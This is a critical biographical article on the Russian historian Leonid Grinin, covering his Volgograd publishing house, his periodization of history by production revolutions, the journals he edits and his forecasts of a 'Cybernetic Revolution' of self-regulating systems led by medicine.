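# Leonid Grinin: his career in Volgograd and Moscow, his journals and his forecasts

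## Teacher, publisher and theorist in Volgograd, 1958 to 2001

Leonid Efimovich Grinin (born 1958) is a Russian philosopher of history and historical sociologist from the Volgograd region, in the south of European Russia. He runs a publishing house for schoolteachers, edits academic journals and holds research posts in Moscow. Readers who follow AI forecasts may come across him because he uses a theory of all of human history, starting about 40,000 years ago, to date future technological changes. In *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History* (2007), he expected the next great breakthrough to begin in the 2030s or 2040s. He has since described it as the spread of self-regulating systems, which are technical or biological systems, including AI, that control their own operation with little or no human intervention.

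The core of the theory dates from the 1990s, when Grinin was a provincial publisher with a teacher's diploma. Almost everything on record about his early life comes from Grinin himself or from organisations he belongs to.

### Rural schools and Uchitel

Grinin was born on 16 December 1958 in Kamyshin, a town in the Volgograd region, according to Bakhtin (2016), in *Философы современной России*, a biographical dictionary of Russian philosophers. Bakhtin writes in the preface that the philosophers wrote the full-length entries themselves and paid for the edition, so the entry is best read as Grinin's own account. In 1980 he took a history degree at the Serafimovich teacher-training institute in Volgograd. *Leonid Efimovich Grinin*, his staff page at HSE University, one of his later employers in Moscow, lists the same degree and year.

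The next nine years are poorly documented. P2P Foundation's *Leonid Grinin*, a short biography copied from a YouTube page, covers them in one sentence: he began as a teacher in rural schools, and in the 1980s he founded a publishing firm to develop educational materials. It doesn't name the schools or give dates for the teaching.

The firm is Uchitel ("Teacher"), which gives 1989 as its founding year in an undated description of its business. It sells teaching guides, visual aids and CDs to teachers, heads, psychologists and speech therapists in schools and kindergartens, and publishes some titles for pupils and students. Customers buy through bookshops and dealers, from an online shop, or by post with payment on delivery. The company reports about 3,000 teaching aids in more than 80 series, and more than 40 new books a month. It also says the trade journal *Knizhnoe Delo* ranked it 23rd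 among all Russian publishers and second among those outside the capital, but gives no year or measure (titles, copies or sales). The mention of CDs suggests that the figures are old. By its 25th anniversary, the company had started to develop online learning (Uchitel Publishing House, 2014).

The P2P Foundation biography is the main source for the claim that Grinin founded and directs Uchitel. The company's description and its anniversary notice do not mention him, and his entry in Bakhtin's dictionary lists his posts at some length but omits the firm. His bibliography supports the connection, however, since Uchitel published his first theoretical book in 1995 and 1996.

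### The research degrees

Russia has two research degrees. The first, Candidate of Sciences, is at the same international level as a PhD, according to HSE University. The second, Doctor of Sciences, is a higher doctorate that normally requires a second dissertation.

According to Bakhtin, Grinin defended his Candidate dissertation, "Periodization of the Historical Process", at Moscow State University in 1996 and his doctoral dissertation, "The Role of Productive Forces in the World Historical Process", at Bauman Moscow State Technical University in 2001. HSE University dates the two degrees to 1997 and 2002. The most likely explanation is that the dictionary gives the year of each defence and the university gives the year of the award, because a state commission has to confirm a Russian degree after the defence, but this explanation is in neither source.

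English-language biographies mostly give his qualifications only as "PhD". *Grinin, Leonid*, the author page on the website that carries his journals, lists no other degree. This slightly understates his qualifications, because "PhD" fits the Candidate degree and leaves out the higher one. It also omits the field of the higher degree, which is philosophy, although he first trained in history.

### The first books

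Grinin published his theory before Moscow State University examined any of it. The first version came out in three volumes in 1995 and 1996, and its later editions are titled *Philosophy, Sociology and Theory of History*. From 1997 to 2001 he serialized *Formations and Civilizations* in the Russian journal *Philosophy and Society*, of which he was chief editor by 2016. The chapter on the concept of civilization, from 1998, fills 85 pages, and the chapter on production, from 2000, took up three issues. *Productive Forces and Historical Process* first appeared in 2000, and its third edition, from 2006, has 272 pages.

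Grinin therefore published much of this work through his own firm or in a journal he edited then or later. The two dissertation defences are the clearest sign of outside scrutiny in the period.

### Four production principles

Grinin studies what he calls the historical process, the long movement from small, isolated societies towards a single interacting humankind. This is narrower than world history, and he selects facts according to their bearing on that movement. He divides the process into four stages, which he calls formations.

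The term "formation" comes from Marx's historical materialism, the theory that the way people produce their living shapes their politics and ideas. In that theory, a formation is a type of society based on a particular form of property. Soviet textbooks listed five: primitive communism, slavery, feudalism, capitalism and communism. Grinin also makes the formation his central category in *Formations and Civilizations*, but he warns that his concept differs from Marx's and drops the adjective "socio-economic" from its name.

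Grinin dates the four formations using the production principle, his term for a major stage in the development of the world's productive forces (roughly, the tools, skills, labour and natural resources that people produce with). The four principles are hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, industrial and information-scientific. In a note to the 2007 article, Grinin explains that a production principle differs from Marx's "mode of production" because it excludes property relations and describes only the world as a whole, whereas a mode of production can describe a single country. Slave-owning Rome and feudal France therefore both fall into the craft-agrarian stage. By the same logic, a Soviet steelworks and an American one both belong to the industrial stage, although Grinin does not use this example.

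Grinin keeps a weaker form of Marx's stress on productive forces. He denies that any sphere of life dominates absolutely, but he thinks changes in production are more likely to set off changes elsewhere than the reverse. Better production yields more surplus and more people, and both put pressure on the rest of society. Neighbours can also copy a better plough, but not the lucky war or unusually good land that made another society rich. Finally, the whole population, including the poor, uses production techniques, while law, politics and religion are usually the work of elites.

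A production revolution opens each principle after the hunter-gatherer one. Grinin sets a high bar for the term. The change must bring into use a new resource that is widespread and either renewable or very hard to exhaust, and it must raise the productivity of labour or land by orders of magnitude. He counts three such revolutions, and each has two bursts of innovation with a long period of diffusion between them:

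- The Agrarian Revolution began with hoe farming and herding. Its second burst was intensive agriculture, with irrigation or the plough.
- The Industrial Revolution began in the 15th and 16th centuries with seafaring, trade and water-powered machinery. The familiar revolution of steam and factories, from the 18th century to the 1830s, is its second burst.
- The Information-Scientific Revolution, which Grinin later renamed the Cybernetic Revolution, began in the 1940s and 1950s with automation, synthetic materials and above all electronics. Its second burst is still to come.

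Dating the start of the Industrial Revolution to the 15th century is unusual. Grinin notes that the idea of an early industrial revolution is widely accepted in Western scholarship but has few supporters in Russia.

### From past proportions to future dates

The 2007 article appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, a journal that Uchitel publishes and Grinin co-edits. A shorter version, *Production Revolutions and the Periodization of History* (2007), came out in the *Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences*. In the longer version, Grinin divides every production principle into six phases. The production revolution takes up the first three, which are an initial burst of innovation, its diffusion and a second burst. In the fourth phase, the new technology reaches most regions and industries. In the fifth it approaches its limits, and in the sixth the elements of the next principle begin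 to appear. Most of the adjustment in politics, law and ideas happens in these later phases. Grinin uses this pattern to explain why innovation in production slowed in the last centuries BCE and the first millennium CE, when, in his view, most creative energy went into states, armies and culture.

The table gives the length of each phase in years. The outer dates come from Grinin's diagrams at the end of the article. In the last row, everything after the first phase is a forecast.

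| Production principle | Dates | I | II | III | IV | V | VI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 38,000–8000 BCE | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Craft-agrarian | 8000 BCE–1430 CE | 2,700 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 600 | 9,400 |
| Industrial | 1430–1955 | 170 | 130 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 525 |
| Information-scientific | 1955–2090 or 2115 | 40–45 | 35–40 | 25–30 | 15–20 | 10–15 | 10 | 135–160 |

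Each principle is much shorter than the one before, but Grinin argues that the phases keep roughly the same proportions. He divides the length of a phase by the length of the whole principle. The first hunter-gatherer phase took 10,000 of 30,000 years, or 33.3 per cent. The first phase took about 29 per cent of the craft-agrarian principle and 32 per cent of the industrial one, so the average is about 31.5 per cent.

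When Grinin wrote, only the first phase of the fourth principle was over, and he dated it from 1955 to between 1995 and 2000. If those 40 to 45 years are 31.5 per cent of the whole, the whole will last between about 127 and 143 years and end between 2082 and 2098. Second phases have averaged about 25 per cent, so the third phase should start between about 2027 and 2036. Grinin's published dates are a little later, with the third phase starting between 2030 and 2040 and the whole ending between 2090 and 2115. These dates fit the craft-agrarian proportions better than the average ones. The third phase matters most for technology forecasts because it brings the revolution's second burst of innovation. In 2007 Grinin guessed that this burst might start with changes to human biology.

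### How much the proportions can bear

The main weakness is that the pattern rests on three completed cycles whose boundaries Grinin chose, and small changes to those boundaries matter a good deal. He puts the beginning of truly human culture between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago and uses the later date "to facilitate our calculation". With the earlier date, the first hunter-gatherer phase would fill 50 per cent of its cycle instead of 33, and the cycle would no longer resemble the other two. Moving the end of the 1955–1995 phase by five years moves the end of the forecast by about sixteen.

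The proportions also vary more than Grinin's word "stable" suggests. He calculates that the first two hunter-gatherer phases together lasted 225 per cent as long as the next two. From his table, the same ratio is about 179 per cent for the craft-agrarian principle and 188 per cent for the industrial one. Nor do the principles shorten by a consistent rule that could be used to check the forecast. The craft-agrarian principle lasted about a third as long as the hunter-gatherer one, but the industrial principle lasted about an eighteenth as long as the craft-agrarian. The forecast depends almost entirely on the proportions within each principle and on the dating of one forty-year phase.

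Grinin criticises other historians for using different criteria to mark the boundaries of different periods. Yet he ties his own Stone Age phases to the advance and retreat of the glaciers, and ends a craft-agrarian phase around 200 BCE with the rise of giant states from Rome to China. He justifies using the glaciers by counting the natural environment as part of the productive forces, and says it matters more where technology is weak. The rise of giant states is harder to reconcile with a scheme that is supposed to be based on production.

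Grinin anticipates some of this, writing that figures and cycles "cannot prove too much by themselves", especially for ancient periods, and calling the lengths of the future phases "highly hypothetical". In his view, a general theory must explain the facts better than its rivals do. By that reasonable standard, the date of the 2030s illustrates the theory but doesn't support it. Elsewhere in the article he is less careful and says that the calculations "convincingly" support the recurring cycles.

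He also addresses an objection about where the acceleration leads. He plots the stages on a scale that counts each new production principle as a tenfold step, and finds that the curve looks hyperbolic. A hyperbolic curve, of the form C/(t₀ − t), goes to infinity as the time t approaches a fixed date t₀, whereas an exponential curve grows ever faster but stays finite at every date. The result depends partly on the scale, which Grinin again chose himself. In *The World System History Periodization and Mathematical Models of Socio-Historical Processes*, Andrey Korotayev, later Grinin's closest collaborator, had already responded to a 2006 version of the argument. He began by checking whether the curves were closer to a hyperbola or an exponential.

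Grinin admits that a history running to infinity is "a bit embarrassing". The historian Igor Diakonoff had pointed out that stages of history cannot keep getting shorter until a new one begins every second. Grinin replies that his curve tracks only technology, and that a society as a whole cannot for long change faster than its slowest part. Morals and religious outlooks change only as new generations replace old ones. But his dates would place all the upheavals of the 2040s to the 2090s within the lifetime of people born in the 2010s, and he doubted that human minds and bodies could cope with such rapid change.

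## Founding journals and working with Andrey Korotayev, from 2002

Grinin developed his theory of history in Russian and published much of it through his own firm. In 2002 he began to reach readers abroad by starting an English-language journal, *Social Evolution & History*, with two Moscow scholars, Dmitri Bondarenko and Andrey Korotayev. Bondarenko is an anthropologist who studies Africa, particularly the old kingdom of Benin. Korotayev studied ancient and medieval Yemen before turning to mathematical models of world population and economic growth. He became Grinin's regular co-author and later headed his research unit at HSE University.

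### Two journals in English

In *Invitation to Subscription*, Alexeev (2002) announced the new journal on a mailing list about Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. He pointed out that dozens of journals had "biological evolution" in their titles and hardly any had "social evolution". The editors wanted theoretical work that would join anthropology, history, sociology and philosophy, and ruled out "essentialist" or postmodern articles that denied the validity of studying social evolution. Many journals have such a programme, but it means the editors are unlikely to publish a challenge to the basic premise of Grinin's work.

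The first issue had seven articles. Six were by outside scholars, including the sociologist Randall Collins and the anthropologists Robert Carneiro and Henri Claessen, and the three editors wrote the seventh together. The issue's date is uncertain. Alexeev gives July 2002, the online archive of *Social Evolution & History* gives March, and a later reprint of the editors' article gives June.

Uchitel Publishing House announced a second journal, the *Journal of Globalization Studies*, for the second half of 2009, with Grinin, Korotayev and the philosopher Alexander Chumakov as editors, but it did not appear until May 2010. The present editors are Grinin, Korotayev, Victor de Munck of Vilnius University and James Sheffield of Victoria University of Wellington, and Chumakov is on the board. The journal's website gives two accounts of its founding, one with four editors and one with three (two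 Russians and a New Zealander), so de Munck may have joined after the launch. The editors say they want to bring Western and non-Western views of globalization together, and their list of topics includes global forecasts. The journal uses Uchitel's postal address in Volgograd. Lomonosov Moscow State University describes its Faculty of Global Studies as an associate in the publication.

Each journal comes out twice a year, and neither charges authors. At *Social Evolution & History*, the editorial staff read every submission and a senior editor chooses which ones go to referees. Review typically takes up to 90 days. If the referees contradict each other, the editors seek a further opinion, and the senior editor makes the final decision. Referees normally stay anonymous, but the published procedure does not require the editors to hide an author's name from them, so referees may know when they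 are reviewing a paper by one of the editors.

ИСТИНА, Moscow State University's research database, lists *Social Evolution & History* as indexed in Scopus and, since 2017, in the Emerging Sources Citation Index, the part of Web of Science for journals that pass its quality checks but need not pass its tests of citation impact. The listing is evidence that outside indexers accepted the journal, but it gives no citation score to show how often the journal is cited.

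The journals' boards show no obvious mass resignation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which led many Western institutions to cut ties with Russian ones. *Social Evolution & History* had 15 board members in 2002 and now lists 12, six of them at institutions outside Russia. Four of the original members are no longer listed: Patricia Crone, Melvin Ember, Alf Lüdtke and Declan Quigley. The first three died before 2022. The one new member is Peter Skalník, a Czech anthropologist. At the *Journal of Globalization Studies*, ten of the 12 board members work outside Russia. Both current lists are undated, however, and being listed is weak evidence that someone still takes part.

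Uchitel also publishes journals in Russian, including *Philosophy and Society*, *History and the Present* and, since 2008, *Age of Globalization*. Grinin also co-edits several English-language yearbooks. The main ones are *Evolution*, *History & Mathematics* and *Kondratieff Waves*, which is about a proposed cycle of about 40 to 60 years in the world economy.

### The Volgograd Center for Social Research

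In these years Grinin also began to list a second Volgograd institution as his affiliation. His 2004 chapter *The Early State and Its Analogues* lists Uchitel, while *Early State, Developed State, Mature State* (2008) lists the Volgograd Center for Social Research.

Grinin doesn't seem to have simply moved from Uchitel to the Center. *Social Evolution & History*'s instructions to authors, titled *Information for contributors*, survive in two undated versions. The version that lists him at Uchitel mentions back issues up to 2008, while the one that lists him at the Center mentions them only up to 2007.

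His author page, *Grinin, Leonid*, lists him as the Center's director. *Evolution*, a yearbook by Grinin, Carneiro and colleagues, names the Center on its title page beside an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences and two Moscow universities. None of these documents gives a founding date, names another member of staff, mentions any research the Center produced, or explains its relation to Uchitel. The Center could be a small research group or little more than a scholarly address for Grinin.

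### Alternatives to the state

The first issue included the editors' own article on the origin of the state, *Alternative Pathways of Social Evolution* (Bondarenko, Grinin and Korotayev 2002). In it, they disputed the sequence of band, tribe, chiefdom and state that the American anthropologist Elman Service had made standard. A chiefdom is a group of communities under one permanent ruler. In Service's sequence, societies become more unequal and authoritarian as they become more complex, at least until they reach the agrarian state. The three editors accept that complexity, inequality and authoritarianism tend to go together, but they deny that complexity requires a ruler at the top.

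They place all societies on an axis between two extremes, though no known society sits wholly at either end. They call one end "heterarchy", a term they take from the archaeologist Carole Crumley. In a heterarchy the members either have no ranks or can be ranked in several different ways. A citizen of Athens might rank low in the army but high in wealth or religious office, so he was not simply superior or inferior to another citizen. They propose the word "homoarchy" for the other end, where people can be ranked in only one way. In a totalitarian regime, for example, the ruled never outrank the rulers in anything.

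The editors then look for alternatives at each level of complexity. Most simple hunter-gatherers lived without chiefs, but among most Australian Aboriginal peoples, elders had marked authority over women and younger men. The Ifugao of the Philippines had no strong leaders, though their communities were about as complex as those of the North American north-west coast. Iceland until the mid-13th century and the Cossacks until the end of the 17th were complex societies without a state.

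Their best case is the Middle Eastern tribe, which joined several communities under leaders who had no power to command. Many such tribes formed when chiefdoms broke up, and in many cases society as a whole became more complex as power became less centralized. If so, Service was wrong to treat the tribe as just a step on the way to the chiefdom. The evidence comes mainly from Korotayev's own earlier studies.

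Another argument in the article seems weaker. The editors say that a network of small communities can be as complex as one large state. Many Greek cities were simpler than a large chiefdom, but the Greeks observed a truce for the Olympic Games, travelled between cities to study and teach, and fought Persia together. This may well be true of Greece, but an analyst who can widen the unit from a city to a whole civilization can make almost any well-connected region look as complex as a state. The comparison needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on where the analyst draws the boundary.

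Grinin developed the idea in *The Early State, Its Alternatives and Analogues* (2004), a volume published by Uchitel that he edited with Carneiro, Bondarenko, Korotayev and the archaeologist Nikolay Kradin. His chapter is about "analogues" of the early state, which were stateless societies as large and complex as early states. In his view, some of them had already solved the same problems as early states by other means and were not on their way to statehood.

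In the 2002 article, the three editors treated the Greek city as one of the most impressive alternatives to the state and cited Moshe Berent, who argues that it was stateless. In *On the Stages of the Evolution of Statehood*, Grinin (2025) rejects Berent's view of Athens and says that such scholars wrongly expect an early state to look like a developed one.

### Early, developed and mature states

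Grinin's best-defined contribution to political anthropology amends a theory by Claessen and Skalník. In *The Early State* (1978), they distinguished the early state from the mature state. In an early state, people obeyed a ruler because of kinship with him, his sacred descent and an exchange of gifts and services. A mature state had an effective bureaucracy, a fuller legal order and private ownership of land.

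Grinin noticed that other contributors to the project meant quite different things by "mature". Thomas Bargatzky applied the word to the Aztec and Inca states, while Patricia Shifferd kept it for modern states with rational law. Grinin thought both had a point. The great bureaucratic empires were unlike early kingdoms, but the Industrial Revolution must also have changed the state profoundly, and a scheme with two stages had no room for that. He therefore proposed three:

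- An early state is incomplete. It lacks, or has only in weak form, some of the usual equipment of a state, such as professional officials, regular taxes, territorial districts or written law.
- A developed state has all of these and is centralized. It also gives legal form to the estates, which are hereditary or official ranks with their own rights and duties.
- A mature state belongs to the industrial age. It has a professional bureaucracy, a nation, economic classes in place of estates, and settled rules for transferring power.

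States reach these stages at very different times. By Grinin's dating, Egypt became a developed state in the 16th century BCE, China in the late third century BCE and England only around 1500.

France illustrates all three stages, using Grinin's criteria and dates. Under the early Capetian kings, it was an early state, with a king and a court, but the great nobles kept their own armies and courts of law. Grinin dates the developed stage from the late 13th century, under Philip IV. Philip extended royal justice and taxation, and in 1302 he called an assembly of clergy, nobles and townsmen, which fits the idea of a state organized around estates. Grinin dates the mature stage from the late 17th century, under Louis XIV, whose officials administered the provinces on his behalf.

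This last date fits the definition badly. Louis XIV ruled an agrarian country, and the French estates survived until 1789. Grinin answers that his definitions describe the middle of each stage, while his dates mark only the beginning of a transition. That is reasonable, since states do change gradually. But if a state can enter a stage a century before it has the stage's main features, it is very hard to show that any of the dates is wrong.

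Claessen accepted the idea of three stages but suggested calling them early, mature and modern, because he thought changing the meaning of "mature" would cause confusion. Grinin printed the suggestion in a note but declined it, objecting that "modern" refers to a time and the other words to a quality, and that the industrial states of the 19th century differ from the welfare states of today. In *Urbanization and Political Development of the World System*, published in an outside journal, *Entelequia*, Korotayev and Grinin presented the three-stage version as the better description of political change.

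Grinin's account of what follows the mature state is less settled. In 2008 he saw grounds to think that the mature state's period was ending and that the world was entering a phase of supranational organization. He pointed to the growth of welfare policy as a sign that Western states were already changing into something new. In the 2025 article he still expects a supranational stage, but calls it "a long way off" and notes that a wave of stronger national sovereignty has begun.

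### Great Divergence and Great Convergence

The partnership's largest book in this period is *Great Divergence and Great Convergence* (Springer, 2015). Historians call the wide gap in wealth and power that opened between Europe and Asia by about 1850 the Great Divergence. The Great Convergence is the more recent catching up of poorer countries.

In *Great Divergence and Great Convergence in a Global Perspective*, the American sociologist Jack Goldstone (2015) describes the two camps in the debate that the book enters. The traditional view attributes Europe's lead to long-standing features such as Roman law, competing states and secure property, which implies that other regions would need a very long time to catch up. The California School, to which Goldstone belongs, holds that Asia was roughly level with Europe until about 1750. It argues that Europe then pulled ahead quickly through coal,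 American cotton and a burst of inventions, and that other regions could be expected to follow soon. Later research has weakened both views. Europe did not lead in military technology and science as early as traditional historians thought, but the richest parts of China were probably poorer than the richest parts of Europe by 1800.

Grinin and Korotayev answer with the long Industrial Revolution of Grinin's 2007 article. They date it from 1450 to 1830, with a preparatory period from about 1100, and have the Dutch and British lead its middle phase. Goldstone gives 1760 as the start of the book's last phase, whereas the lengths in Grinin's 2007 table put it at 1730. Historians of Europe could accept either date, but the later one shortens the phase from 100 years to 70, a substantial change for a theory that forecasts from the relative lengths of phases.

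The book's model has three main variables: human capital (measured through education), world population growth, and productivity in each region. Grinin and Korotayev use it to argue that divergence and convergence are two phases of a single process, global modernization. In a Polish review, *O wielkiej dyferencjacji i konwergencji*, Kwiecień (2016) highlights their "law of communicating vessels". They argue that an open world economy weakens the rich core and strengthens the poorer periphery, just as liquid in connected vessels settles at a common level.

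According to Goldstone, the book makes clear that divergence, once it has begun, "inevitably" leads to convergence. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. The world has had one industrial divergence, and fitting a model to its course does not show that no other course was possible. Kwiecień responds to the book with a rival theory, non-Marxian historical materialism.

### Editor, author and publisher

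Goldstone, a leading authority on the subject, calls the book "a remarkable achievement" in its foreword. The foreword appeared again in the *Journal of Globalization Studies* in November 2015, then with small changes as a review in the 2015 *History & Mathematics* yearbook, where Goldstone titled it *On Great Divergence, Great Convergence, Industrial Revolution, and California School*. *Great Divergence and Great Convergence in a Global Perspective* (Goldstone 2016) is the same text, published as a review in *Social Evolution & History*. Uchitel publishes all three periodicals, and Grinin edits them. A reader who finds the reprints separately could easily mistake one endorsement for several.

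Authors may not submit previously published work to either journal. The editors may regard a review as an exception, but *Social Evolution & History* does not mark Goldstone's text as a reprint. Harper's *Review of Leonid Grinin and Andrey Korotayev's ‘Great Divergence and Great Convergence’* (2016), published in one of Grinin's yearbooks, also praised the book, and Grinin and Korotayev thank Harper in the book for editing. Kwiecień's review, in a journal of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, is better evidence of independent interest.

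Grinin also writes often for the journals he edits. Between 2002 and May 2026 he published, alone or with others, at least 24 pieces in *Social Evolution & History* and 14 in the *Journal of Globalization Studies*, a little under one for every two issues. He had one of the seven articles in the first issue of *Social Evolution & History* and one of the 11 in the first issue of the *Journal of Globalization Studies* (2010).

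The 2009 volume of *Social Evolution & History* has at least three of Grinin's articles. Two are in the March issue: *The Pathways of Politogenesis and Models of the Early State Formation* and *The Epoch of the Initial Politogenesis*, which he wrote with Korotayev. Both concern "politogenesis", the formation of political institutions. The 2023 volume has at least four. Three of those are in the September issue, including *Social Evolution*, also written with Korotayev.

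Under both journals' rules, editors should hand a manuscript to a colleague if they have a conflict of interest, which expressly includes collaboration with an author. Grinin and Korotayev should therefore both step aside when they write together. At *Social Evolution & History* that leaves Bondarenko, who has written and edited with both of them, although the rule also lets another board member take over. Grinin's articles of 2008 and 2025 do not name who handled them, so outsiders cannot check whether the editors followed the rule. The ethics statement of *Social Evolution & History* was also carelessly adapted and twice calls the journal the *Journal of Globalization Studies*.

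Outside scholars also took part in the journals. Skalník and the economist Graeme Snooks each guest-edited an early special issue, and scholars who did not need Grinin's patronage, such as Collins, wrote for both journals. Nothing in the record shows that referees treated Grinin's papers leniently. But publication in these journals cannot count as independent approval of his ideas, because he helps to run them and is linked to the firm that owns the press.

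His work with other publishers is more useful for that purpose, though some of it is less useful than the rest. Springer issued a second book with Korotayev and the political scientist Arno Tausch in 2016, and the American firm Eliot Werner published a volume on chiefdoms that he edited with Carneiro and Korotayev in 2017. Lambert Academic Publishing, which brought out his *The Evolution of Statehood* in 2011, is a print-on-demand publisher and much less selective. His author page credits him with more than 470 publications, but he reuses material, so that total should be treated with some caution. An article on population ageing, for example, appears under the same title in the *Journal of Globalization Studies* and in two yearbooks.

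## Posts in Moscow and the theory of the Cybernetic Revolution, from 2012

In the 2010s Grinin added two research posts in Moscow to his work in Volgograd. He has been at HSE University since 2014, according to its staff page, which lists Korotayev as his supervisor. The page gives a Moscow office but a fax number with Volgograd's dialling code, so he has probably kept a base in that city.

Grinin's other post is at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences, where his author page, *Grinin, Leonid*, lists him as a senior research professor. The page gives no start date, but he probably joined between 2016, when he gave only HSE as his affiliation in print, and 2022, by which time he gave both.

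The academy's Eurasian Center for Big History & System Forecasting is part of the institute. Big History studies cosmic, biological and human history as one continuous story. The author page lists Grinin as the Center's deputy director, while a short World Economic Forum profile calls him its director. The Forum's profile is probably later, because it lists more than 500 publications and the author page more than 470. He may have been promoted in between, though neither profile mentions it. Both place him in HSE's Laboratory for Destabilization Risk Monitoring, which also appears as the Center for Stability and Risk Analysis, apparently a new name for the same group.

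The HSE staff page also lists Grinin as a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences from 2010 and an "acting" member from 2011, a mistranslation of the Russian term for a full member. This academy is a voluntary association founded in the last years of the Soviet Union. It is separate from the state academy, the Russian Academy of Sciences, and a research post at one of the state academy's institutes does not make Grinin a member there.

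In 2012 the International N. D. Kondratieff Foundation gave Grinin its Gold Kondratieff Medal. The foundation promotes the work of Nikolai Kondratieff, the Soviet economist who proposed that economies move in long waves. The medal is a sign of standing among researchers who study such waves, but most economists doubt that the waves exist.

### Anton Grinin and the three phases

Leonid Grinin developed the theory of the Cybernetic Revolution into its present form with Anton Grinin, who has a doctorate in biology. Anton's author page lists him as a leading researcher at the Volgograd Center for Social Research, where Leonid also works. Their main books are *From Biface to Nanorobots* (2015, in Russian; a biface is a stone hand axe) and *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems* (2016). Uchitel published both.

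In 2007 Leonid Grinin had only guessed that the next burst of innovation might start with human biology. The joint work turns the guess into a detailed forecast. Grinin and Grinin (2015), in *Global Technological Perspectives in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution*, divide the revolution into three phases:

- The scientific-information phase, the first burst of innovation, ran from the 1950s to the 1990s.
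- The modernization phase began in the 1990s and should last until the 2030s. Computers and mobile phones become cheap, easy to use and common, but fewer basic inventions appear.
- The phase of self-regulating systems should begin in the 2030s or 2040s and end in the 2060s or 2070s.

The Grinins use the middle phase to explain the slowdown in technical progress that several economists saw since the 1970s. In their account, the gap between rich and poor countries cannot keep widening forever, and the economy cannot keep changing faster than politics. New basic technologies also need suitable laws and institutions before they can spread. The Grinins therefore expected 10 to 15 years of "serious and painful changes" before the next breakthrough, with slower growth in developing countries and more international tension.

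This shows why a pause might suit the world as a whole, but not why an inventor or investor would wait. Generative AI arrived during the supposed lull, and Grinin wrote about it in articles published in 2024.

### What counts as self-regulating

The word "cybernetic" comes from cybernetics, the science of control and feedback that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017), in *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing*, write that a self-regulating system responds to feedback from its environment "in a pre-programmed and intelligent way". Their examples include satellites, pilotless planes, medical ventilators, self-driving cars and programs that trade shares. They also expect systems that remove human error, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver.

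Every AI system is self-regulating in this sense, but so are other systems, such as engineered organisms that clean up pollution or artificial antibodies that protect a patient. Most of today's self-regulating systems are machines or computer programs. The three authors expect the final phase to bring many more in medicine, farming and the environment, with systems that are more complex and autonomous.

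The definition is so broad that, without the word "intelligent", it would cover the governor on an 18th-century steam engine, which held the speed steady with no operator. The new systems must therefore differ from earlier ones in their number, complexity and biological character. None of these has a stated threshold, so it would be hard to tell whether the final phase had begun on time.

### Why medicine, and what MANBRIC means

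Grinin and his co-authors expect the final phase to start in one or two innovative branches of medicine. Their model is the British cotton industry, where the factory age began with a narrow problem, the mismatch between the speeds of spinning and weaving. Solving it led to much wider invention because machines, coal and primitive steam engines were already available.

They give several reasons for choosing medicine. People will always pay for health, and patients and doctors resist new technology less than people in other fields do. Demand will grow as populations age and the middle class in developing countries expands. Medicine can also draw on almost every other advanced technology. They expect the new treatments to take two or three decades to go from first steps to common use.

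They call the resulting cluster MANBRIC, for medical, additive (3D printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies, with the letters ordered for ease of pronunciation. In 2015 the Grinins had used a shorter version, MBNRIC, without 3D printing. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, in *The MANBRIC-Technologies in the Forthcoming Technological Revolution*, equate the same breakthrough with the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The claim that medicine will hold the other fields together is riskier than the list itself, which is unlikely to miss the next important field because it covers so much of modern technology and can be extended.

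Grinin and colleagues support this with patent figures from 1985 to 2014. They compare two groups of fields. The first is the four fields with the most applications in 1985, including electrical machinery and machine tools. The second is medical technology, pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and computing, which had caught up by the end of the period. But they chose the first group because its fields were at their peak in 1985, so a later fall in their share was likely. The second group also includes computing, the leading technology of the revolution's earlier phases. Health-related patents did grow fast, but the figures don't show whether medicine led the other fields or simply grew alongside them.

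A heart implant could combine medicine, biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing in a system that regulates itself. Grinin and Grinin describe chips that connect to heart cells, record their activity and send the readings to an outside device, but a doctor still has to interpret them and decide on treatment. If the implant also carried a drug in liposomes, tiny spheres of fat that can deliver medicine to a precise spot, it could measure the heartbeat, release a dose if it fell outside a safe range and measure again to check whether the dose had worked. Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose already work on this principle.

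The Grinins also describe an artificial immune system in which a tiny robot would travel through the body, collect germs and break them down into compounds the body could use.

### Warnings about altering the body

The same article predicts an average life expectancy of up to 100 years and a considerable fall in the number of doctors because of automation and remote care. It also warns that the power to change the human body radically might raise "unprecedented ethical issues" and seriously damage family, gender and morals. For example, an artificial womb might let people have children at any age and perhaps regardless of gender.

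They want societies to look for legal and social safeguards before the changes arrive. They do not propose any particular law or limit, or explain why a wider choice of who can have children would damage the family, a claim many readers would dispute.

In *Cyborgization*, Grinin and Grinin (2020) ask whether a person might one day consist mainly or completely of artificial material. The question follows from their forecast that artificial organs will be among the main benefits of the final phase, since a patient who replaces one failing organ after another gradually becomes more artificial.

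### The next Kondratieff wave and an ageing world

The 2017 paper appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, an Elsevier journal outside Grinin's control, and it is the best short statement of the theory. In it, the authors combine production revolutions with Kondratieff waves. Each wave has an upward phase of 20 to 30 years, when the economy grows faster, and a downward phase of similar length. Kondratieff noticed that many important inventions appear in the downward phase, while industry mostly adopts them in the next upswing. Later researchers matched each wave with a set of technologies, and Grinin and colleagues use this version:

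| Wave | Approximate dates | Leading technologies |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1780s–1840s | Textiles |
| Second | 1840s–1890s | Railways, coal, steel |
| Third | 1890s–1940s | Electricity, chemicals, heavy engineering |
| Fourth | 1940s–early 1980s | Cars, synthetic materials, electronics |
| Fifth | 1980s–about 2020 | Microelectronics, personal computers |
| Sixth (forecast) | 2020s or 2030s–2050s or 2060s | MANBRIC |

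In their main scenario, the sixth wave starts in the 2020s for ordinary economic reasons, such as fast growth in poorer regions. The final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution joins it in the 2030s and makes it unusually strong.

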